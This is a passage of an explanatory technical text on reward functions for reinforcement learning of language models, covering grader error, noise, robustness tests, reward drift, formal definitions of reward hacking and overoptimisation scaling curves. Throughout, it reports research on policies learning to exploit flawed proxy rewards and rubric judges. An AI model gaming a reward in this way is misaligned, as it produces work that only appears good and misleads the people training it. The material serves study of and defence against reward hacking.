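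Another of their experiments shows that a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that training will improve the model. They injected 20% false positives, along with 5% false negatives for some answer formats and 45% for others. The same answer to a problem always got the same verdict. $J$ was 0.75 for the first group of formats and 0.35 for the second, yet training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with the first correction raised it to 31.2, and training with the second raised it to 31.9. Gupta and Joshi report that the second correction failed in a different study where the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

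### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

$J$ treats all wrong answers alike. Shang and colleagues look at individual answers and ask whether a wrongly scored answer gains probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer $y$, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes the logit at the rate

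$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

which is the answer's current probability times its advantage. The logit therefore rises fastest for answers that score above average and are already common. This leads to the following categories.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can end up giving the bad answer |
| A bad answer scores above average but below the best one, and starts out more likely than it | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on the bad answer |
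| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Usually benign, because the answer still loses probability, unless it is the best one |
| An answer that the starting policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign in a run of limited length |
| A mediocre answer that starts out more likely than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial, because the policy is less likely to get stuck on it |

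To show the last effect, Shang and colleagues ran simulations with true rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 19% of the time, and each of 80 bad ones 1% of the time. The average reward is −0.638. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.638 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.19 × 1.438 = 0.27. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the faster rise of the mediocre answer's logit makes the best answer less likely, even though it has the highest reward.

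The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and the average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer now has an advantage of only about 0.2 and is still rare, so its logit hardly moves. The policy can eventually shift to the best answer, but it may take a very long time.

Suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average drops to −0.98, and the best answer is the only one that scores above it. Its logit rises at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 while all the others fall, so its probability grows from the start. Training therefore reaches the best answer sooner with the wrong reward than with the true one. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They also used these categories to design versions of ranking accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm.

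The effect of rewarding a mediocre answer depends on how much it has in common with the best one. If learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, the reward may not hinder training. A median function that fails only on lists of even length already sorts the list and finds the middle, so a policy that writes it may be close to writing the correct program. A look-up table of stored medians has much less in common with that program, so rewarding it would be riskier.

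The theory makes three simplifications. It assumes that each answer has fixed features and that its logit is a weighted sum of them, whereas a neural network's features change during training. It also assumes that training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps, and that there is only one prompt. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends in simulations that estimated the gradients from sampled answers, but the proofs don't establish how long a real language model would get stuck.

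### When to give partial credit

A reward that gives partial credit can create the same kind of trap. Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each included two extra instructions from IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

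When the untrained model followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model initially followed both about equally often, either reward tended to work well. But the starting rates alone don't determine which reward works better. In some cases with very unequal rates, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

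Suppose the model follows one instruction 60% of the time and the other 5% of the time, independently. It follows both in 3% of its answers, so with the all-or-nothing reward, about 22% of groups of eight answers contain a success. If the model follows the harder instruction only 0.1% of the time, that falls to about 0.5% of groups, and training would make very little progress. Partial credit is then one way to get learning started, but trainers who use it should track each instruction separately, because the average reward can rise to 0.5 while the model learns nothing about the harder one.

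## Does the reward stay consistent across repeats, rewordings and training?

Error rates describe how a reward grades one set of answers, with each answer written one way and graded once. An answer may get a different score if it is graded again, or if it is reworded without changing its content. The reward may also become less accurate as training changes the policy's answers. These three problems need separate tests, because a reward can pass one test and fail another. For example, a rule that counts lines of code gives the same score each time it grades an unchanged program, but a different score if the program is reformatted to take up more lines.

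### Scoring the same answer several times

To measure repeat noise, a trainer has the judge score each answer several times in separate runs. For example, the judge might rate four programs for one prompt, three times each.

| Program | Scores | Mean | Variance of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 10, 6 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6, 4, 8 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 7, 3, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 1, 5, 3 | 3 | 4 |

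The noise variance $N$ is the average variance within a program, which is 4. The four means have a variance of 4.33, but some of this is noise that remains after averaging only three scores. That remainder is $N/3$, or 1.33. Subtracting it leaves a signal variance $S$ of 3, which measures how far apart the programs' scores would be if the judge read each program a very large number of times. The reliability of the mean of $k$ scores is

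$$R_k = \frac{S}{S + N/k}$$

A single score from this judge has a reliability of 3/7, or 0.43. The mean of four scores has a reliability of 0.75, and a reliability of 0.9 requires twelve scores. If $S$ and $N$ are equal, reliability rises from 0.5 for one score to 0.8 for the mean of four. If scores are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.5 means that they rank two random answers in the same order as the answers' long-run averages 75% of the time. At a reliability of 0.8, this rises to 85%.

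The trainer should calculate $S$ separately for each prompt. Suppose differences in average score between prompts add 9 to the variance between answers. Pooling all the answers would then raise the apparent reliability of a single score from 0.43 to 12/16, or 0.75. GRPO and RLOO compare answers to the same prompt, so the extra 9 doesn't help them tell better answers from worse ones.

Averaging removes only the errors that vary between readings. If the judge always adds two points for a confident comment, the mean of a hundred scores still includes those two points. The formula counts the bonus as signal because it creates a consistent difference between programs. High reliability is therefore no evidence of accuracy. Fixing the judge's random seed can make repeated scores identical, but it hides the noise from this test without making the scores more accurate.

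Test suites can also be inconsistent across repeats. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program, for instance because of a time limit. If each of 50 tests independently fails a correct program once in 1,000 runs, the program fails the suite 4.9% of the time. In a group of eight correct programs, there is then a 33% chance that at least one fails. With a perfectly consistent suite, all eight would get the same reward and the policy wouldn't change. If one fails by chance, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. Rerunning the suite after each failure cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program to about 0.2%, but it also gives a faulty program a second chance to pass by luck.

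The reference standard can also be noisy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a language model to propose better recipes for training small language models. They tested a proposal by training a small model with it and measuring the model's error on held-out text, in bits per byte. To estimate the noise, they ran each unmodified recipe three times. The standard deviation was 0.0007 on a task from the NanoChat model family and 0.0056 on one from the OLMo-3 family.

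With noise of 0.0007, comparing single runs would put two NanoChat proposals whose true effects differ by 0.001 in the wrong order about 16% of the time. This matters because even with the most successful method Lin and colleagues compared, the best of four proposals improved on the standard recipe by an average of only 0.0012 on this task. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. Assuming normal errors, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

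Scores on mathematics tests with an answer key also vary between runs, because the model's answers vary. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) evaluated one trained model twice on the same 500 problems, with four answers to each. The model scored 73.90% in one run and 74.85% in the other, so a one-point difference between two trained models could easily be noise.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

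A trainer can test how a reward responds to wording, format, length and order by making a change that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how many verdicts change. The order of a judge's options is one of the easiest things to test. Agnihotri and Kapoor used Qwen3.8-27B as a judge and read its verdict from the probabilities it assigned to the possible replies. On answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations, where the only options were "correct" and "incorrect", accuracy was 5.4 points lower when they showed the options in only one order than when they averaged over both. A version of the same model with a specially trained output layer lost at most 0.8 points.

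*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of changes, applying 28 kinds of edit to items from the original RewardBench. Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the better answer should still score higher after the edit.

| Type of edit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text, spaces around punctuation, a random web address at the end |
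| Imitations of everyday noise | Paraphrases, typing errors, translation into Spanish and back |
| Edits for one subject | Shorter variable names in code, swapped answer formats in mathematics, jailbreak prompts around harmful requests |

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading graders from late 2024, seven reward models and three language-model judges. Their edits lowered accuracy for both types and for small and large models, in many cases to below 50%. In RewardBench's mathematics items, correct answers all had their result in a box, while wrong ones all had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that the graders had been relying partly on the format. Rankings also changed, and the reward model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

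Wu and colleagues also trained reward models that are less sensitive to wording. An ordinary model learns to match a human rating $s$ for answer $y$. Theirs also pays a penalty when a paraphrase $\tilde y$ gets a different score, so training minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $\alpha$, the weight of the penalty, was 10. The table shows ranking accuracy before and after the edits.

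| RewardBench subset | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, edited | With penalty, original | With penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty also helped with many edits other than paraphrases. On difficult chat, it roughly halved the drop in accuracy, but about half of that improvement came from a lower starting accuracy. On safety, the model with the penalty had the smaller drop but was less accurate both before and after the edits. A trainer who compared only the drops would have chosen the worse reward for that subset.

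The drop in accuracy can also hide many changed verdicts. If a reward ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly both before and after an edit, ten pairs might have gone from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The trainer should therefore count every pair whose order changes. Even that count may understate the effect on training, because most of these edits alter both answers in the same way, while in a real group of rollouts one answer may have a boxed result and another may not. Wu and colleagues found that some edits barely changed the accuracy but changed the raw scores a lot.

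*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the style of correct and wrong answers to 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and each has a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with headings and lists. The benchmark compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one. A grader that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% when the correct answer is more elaborate, 0% when the wrong one is, and 50% when the styles match.

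| Grader | Correct answer is more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest average score among nearly 40 graders, but swapping the styles of the two answers changed at least 42% of its verdicts. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, Skywork's accuracy was 31% on code and 28% on mathematics. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was plainer. Neither bias shows up in the scores for pairs of answers written in the same style.

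These graders are two years old. Agnihotri and Kapoor report 95.1% for a newer Skywork model on 3,981 pairs from RM-Bench. This is exactly three pairs per prompt, as would be expected if the test compared only answers in the same style. The figure therefore may not show whether the bias towards elaborate answers has shrunk.

### Changes that should matter

A reward that gives every answer the same score passes every consistency test. Trainers should therefore also edit correct answers to make them wrong and check that the score falls.

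Liu and colleagues give the example of a short answer that correctly explains Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it lowered the score from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B only from 4.48 to 4.47. Making the wrong answer longer, without fixing the mistake, raised the score to 4.66. If these three answers were a group of rollouts in GRPO, the correct one would get an advantage of −0.65 and the long wrong one +1.41.

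For code, a trainer can take programs known to be correct and make two copies of each, one with renamed variables and one with a small fault, such as a median function that returns the upper of the two middle values. The five-list test suite passes both copies, so it correctly accepts the renamed one but misses the fault. The trainer should report how many verdicts changed in each set of copies, since a low number is good for the renamed programs and bad for the faulty ones.

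### When the policy moves away from the tested answers

Trainers usually validate a reward on answers that existed before training. Training then makes answers the reward overrates more common, and may lead the policy to produce kinds of answers the validation didn't cover. A frozen reward can therefore become less accurate as training proceeds.

Lin and colleagues measured this directly. They didn't have the compute to test every proposal, since they estimate that 25,600 real training runs would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours. Instead, they gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments and had it predict how much each proposal would help. They based the reward for training the policy, Qwen3.8-27B, on these predictions. The reward therefore came from a frozen language model with a set of notes, rather than from a reward model trained on comparisons.

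Lin and colleagues kept the notes the same in one run and updated them in another. For the updates, they paused after steps 16, 40, 64 and 96, carried out 31 to 38 of the policy's highest-rated proposals, and added the real results to the notes. At several points in each run, the policy also wrote four proposals for each of 60 situations from tasks it hadn't trained on. The researchers carried out all of these proposals and compared the predicted advantages with the real ones.

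| Measure | Notes | Step 16 | Step 64 | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and real advantages have the same sign | Fixed | 78% | 52% | 43% |
| | Updated | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Proposals with a positive predicted advantage that were really below average | Fixed | 18% | 46% | 55% |
| | Updated | 30–36% | 30–36% | 30–36% |

By step 64, the fixed reward was little better than chance at determining which proposals to reinforce, and by step 128 it was worse. The updated reward was much more stable. At step 16, both runs still used the same notes, so updating can't explain the ten-point difference in their sign agreement. That difference gives a rough idea of the measurement noise, and the later 26-point fall is much larger.

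As a policy's proposals become more alike, they get harder to grade, which could push a reward's accuracy down towards 50%, but not below. Systematic errors better explain the later results, and Lin and colleagues trace one of them. The original notes had no example of changing how much text the model processes before each update in NanoChat training. GPT-6 Sol predicted a reward of +0.7 to +1.25 for this change, but the real value was about −1.46. With fixed notes, the share of NanoChat training proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the run with updated notes, the first revision added seven real tests of the change, which had made the model worse in five of them. The predicted reward then fell to −1.66, and the share of proposals with the change dropped to 8%.

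Because the two policies developed differently, Lin and colleagues also scored the same proposals with both sets of notes. At step 64, the original notes ranked 49% of pairs correctly and the updated ones 64%. At step 128, the figures were 44% and 61%. The policy is the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the updated notes.

When Lin and colleagues tested randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the trained policy's average gain on ordinary language models fell from 0.017 to 0.011 bits per byte. One randomly chosen change to OLMo-3 happened to work well on its training task, and GPT-6 Sol then began to reward it. That change came to make up 53% of the proposals on new OLMo-3 tasks, where it did harm on average.

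### A frozen reward that held up

A frozen reward doesn't always deteriorate. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 5,584 mathematics problems. The reward was their own 26-billion-parameter model's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. They adjusted these probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then kept the reward fixed for 100 training steps. They also checked each of the 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key, which they didn't use for training.

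They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into ten bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar p_b$ is the average predicted probability and $\bar y_b$ is the share that were correct. The error was 0.074 for their reward and 0.141 for a judge that read its probabilities directly from the underlying language model. Both figures pool the whole run, so they can't show drift on their own. But the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and the gap showed no sign of growing.

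Calibration got worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor changed the prompts. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the untrained model mostly failed, the average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The reward still separated right from wrong answers well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89. Much of the overconfidence could be explained by the lower proportion of correct answers, since about 36% were correct in the set used to adjust the probabilities. Evidence that gives an answer a 50% chance of being right in that set gives it only a 27% chance where 17% of answers are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting the probabilities with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

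Several differences could explain why this reward stayed stable and the one with fixed notes didn't. Checking a mathematical answer requires no experiment, whereas GPT-6 Sol had to predict results that its notes didn't cover. The mathematics policy was also much smaller than its grader. A small KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from its starting point, while Lin and colleagues used none. The reward model's own developers produced the evidence for stability, using a single run per reward on one kind of task.

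### What updating a reward costs

Updating a reward makes scores from different stages of training hard to compare. The predicted reward for the NanoChat change fell from a positive value to −1.66, though its real effect was the same. If the average score falls after an update, the policy may have become worse or the reward may have become stricter.

Rescaling can also change the reward for the same predicted gain. Lin and colleagues divide each predicted gain by a scale that they recalculate whenever they update the notes. A predicted gain of 0.006 earns a reward of 3 if the scale is 0.002, but only 2 if the scale is 0.003. They keep the notes and the scale fixed between updates, so scores remain comparable until the next update.

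To separate the two causes, a trainer can save answers from before and after an update and score both sets with both versions of the reward. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| Answers | Old reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| From before the update | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| From after the update | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The training log would show the reward falling from 0.60 to 0.55, but the fall comes from the stricter version of the reward, since both versions score the later answers higher than the earlier ones. Both versions could still share an error, so the trainer also needs the reference standard to confirm that the policy has improved.

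Separate runs also become harder to compare, because each run updates its reward using its own policy's answers. Two runs that start with the same reward end up with different ones, so their average scores are no longer on a common scale. Trainers can compare such runs by using the reference standard to grade both policies' answers to the same prompts. These answers should be sampled at random and kept out of the reward updates. The highest-rated answers are useful for correcting a reward, but they contain an unusually large share of its overestimates, so trainers can't use them to measure its accuracy on everything the policy produces.

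## How far can a reward be optimised before true performance falls?

Updating a reward removes some of its errors, but training then optimises the new version along with whatever errors remain. Ideally, no change in the policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering true performance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward and the average true reward of policy $\pi$. A proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

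$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

### Three policies for the median function

Suppose a model can write only three of the earlier median programs: A (correct), D (correct only for odd-length lists) and E (always wrong). Half of the users' lists have odd length, so the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. A strict test suite passes only A, so the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

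Among the three policies that each always write one program (A, D or E), the true reward ranks A first, D second and E third. The proxy reward also ranks A first but ties D and E. No switch between these policies raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the suite is unhackable for these policies, even though it does not detect the real difference between D and E.

That changes once the policy can mix programs. A policy that always writes D has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. One that writes A 40% of the time and E 60% of the time gets 0.4 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the suite is now hackable. Small changes to a policy can have the same effect. If it writes D three percentage points less often, A one point more and E two points more, its proxy reward rises by 0.01 and its true reward falls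 by 0.005.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. Two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies, which can mix their actions in any proportion, only if one reward is constant or both put every policy in the same order. This is because an average reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, and for a single prompt, two such sums agree about every small shift of probability only if one reward is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Here, the suite would have to score D exactly halfway between E and A. Restricting the comparison to policies that are close to the best, or to those that nearly always choose the same action, doesn't help, because small shifts are still possible.

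If a set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, where each clean room is worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Training a language model changes its probabilities continuously, so this result for finite sets offers little protection.

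The definition is strict, as its authors acknowledge. It treats a loss of 0.005 in true performance the same as a total collapse, and it counts pairs of policies that training would never move between. A hackable proxy can therefore be safe to use for a while. Resistance to gaming is a matter of degree and depends on how hard training optimises the policy.

### Distances, average error and regret

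Researchers have tried to measure how much two reward functions differ by computing a distance between them. EPIC, from 2020, removes certain differences that don't affect the order of policies, then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards. The result is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes more of these differences and rescales the rewards before comparing them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a STARC distance near 0 means the rewards order policies almost identically, and one near 1 means the orders are almost opposite. The distance also bounds the worst-case regret, which is the most true reward that a change of policy can lose without lowering the proxy reward. A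 small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that substantial regret is possible. EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies. *STARC* describes its distances as needing little computation, but its proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and the distance depends on the rewards across all of them. A language model can write far more texts than anyone could score, so the distance would have to be estimated from a sample, which may miss rare texts that optimisation later makes common.

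For the same reason, a low average error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose a proxy scores every answer correctly, from 0 to 1, except for one answer that should score 0 but scores 2. If the starting policy gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the average squared error is only 0.0004. But a policy that maximises the proxy always gives that answer, so it earns no true reward. Making the answer rarer in the starting policy reduces the average error further without changing this outcome.

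Limiting the KL divergence does protect the policy here. Always giving an answer that originally had a probability of 1 in 10,000 requires a divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. With a divergence of 1, the policy can give that answer at most about 16% of the time. We therefore need to know how true performance changes as the divergence grows.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward can be optimised before true performance falls. They used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

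They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does change the distribution of answers, and its KL divergence has a simple formula. If an answer outscores a share $F$ of the policy's answers, best-of-$n$ makes it $nF^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers. The average of $\log F$ over those answers is $-1/n$, so

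$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac1n\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula assumes no ties. It gives a divergence of 0.64 for four answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so each extra unit takes almost three times as many answers.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that these two curves fitted the gold scores, measured relative to the starting policy:

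$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ mainly describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Their values depend on both the optimisation method and the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ |
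| Position of the peak | $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Whole gain lost | At 4 times the peak's KL | At 7.4 times the peak's KL |

One figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score for best-of-$n$, but this is the point at which the score peaks, not the maximum score itself.

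In an example with invented coefficients, best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ peaks at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, with a gain of 1. Reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$ peaks at $d = e^{1.4} \approx 4.06$, a divergence of 16.4, with a gain of 1.01.

| KL divergence | Answers needed for best-of-$n$ | True gain, best-of-$n$ | True gain, reinforcement learning |
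|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a trainer doesn't need to find the exact peak. With these coefficients, best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain. Past the peak, the gain falls back to that level at best-of-3,000, which uses almost 200 times as many samples.

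Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so true performance fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons did. The larger of two policies gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

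Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method isn't a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier and didn't raise the score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Why true performance falls

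Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If an answer's proxy score is $\Delta$ above average, its expected true score is above average by

$$\Delta \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true score, so true performance rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall they observed to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but they stop being better beyond some length.

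One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score, but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model, which is also a stand-in for human judgement, evidently makes mistakes too.

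The curve can also be used to roughly estimate the gain from updating the reward during training. If a trainer retrains the proxy at $k$ equally spaced points along $d$, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, four rounds would add 1.39 at $d = 4$ and more than double the gain. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each update and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

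### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices between answers as a proxy for true performance. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The evidence therefore supports performance rising and then falling as $d$ grows more strongly than it supports the formula's logarithm.

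*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy, and concluded that accuracy alone may not reveal overoptimisation. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, some of the best-of-$K$ curves for coding start to fall as the number of answers grows, which shows that a reward can fail as selection gets stronger.

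A grader can produce such a curve even if it ranks most pairs correctly. For example, suppose a grader scores 16 correct programs and 16 wrong ones. It places every correct program above every wrong one, except for a single wrong program that gets the highest score. The grader still puts 240 of the 256 pairs of correct and wrong programs in the right order, or 94%.

| Programs to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
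|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen program is correct | 50% | 73% | 84% | 75% | 50% | 0% |

The grader helps when it picks from a few programs, because the overrated one is usually not among them, but it always picks the overrated one when given all 32. A trainer should therefore test a grader on as many answers as it will later have to choose from.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain in average true reward can't exceed

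$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most $2\sigma$, and a divergence of 8 at most $4\sigma$. The data set a separate limit because, in this model, comparisons reveal nothing about answers they don't include. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best relevant one among them is only so far above average.

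The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies raising it by about 2.3 nats. Setting the limit too low wastes information in the data, but loosening it further risks overoptimisation.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy can't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Both forms imply steeply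 diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The theory explains the limit on the gain better than the fall after the peak. Its ideal proxy gives each answer the average true reward implied by the data, so optimising it further neither helps nor harms, but real proxies make errors outside their data. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels in their experiments and trained no policy. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

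### Training against a rubric judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied overoptimisation in real training runs with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share met. They trained on each subject twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

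The reference standard was a panel of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A criterion counted as met only if all three judged it met. The panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between the reference reward and the training reward came from the judge's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure.

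Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \cdot [\text{newly credited and rejected by all three}]}{\sum w \cdot [\text{newly credited}]}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, and each bracket is 1 if the description holds and 0 otherwise.

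| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel majority before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
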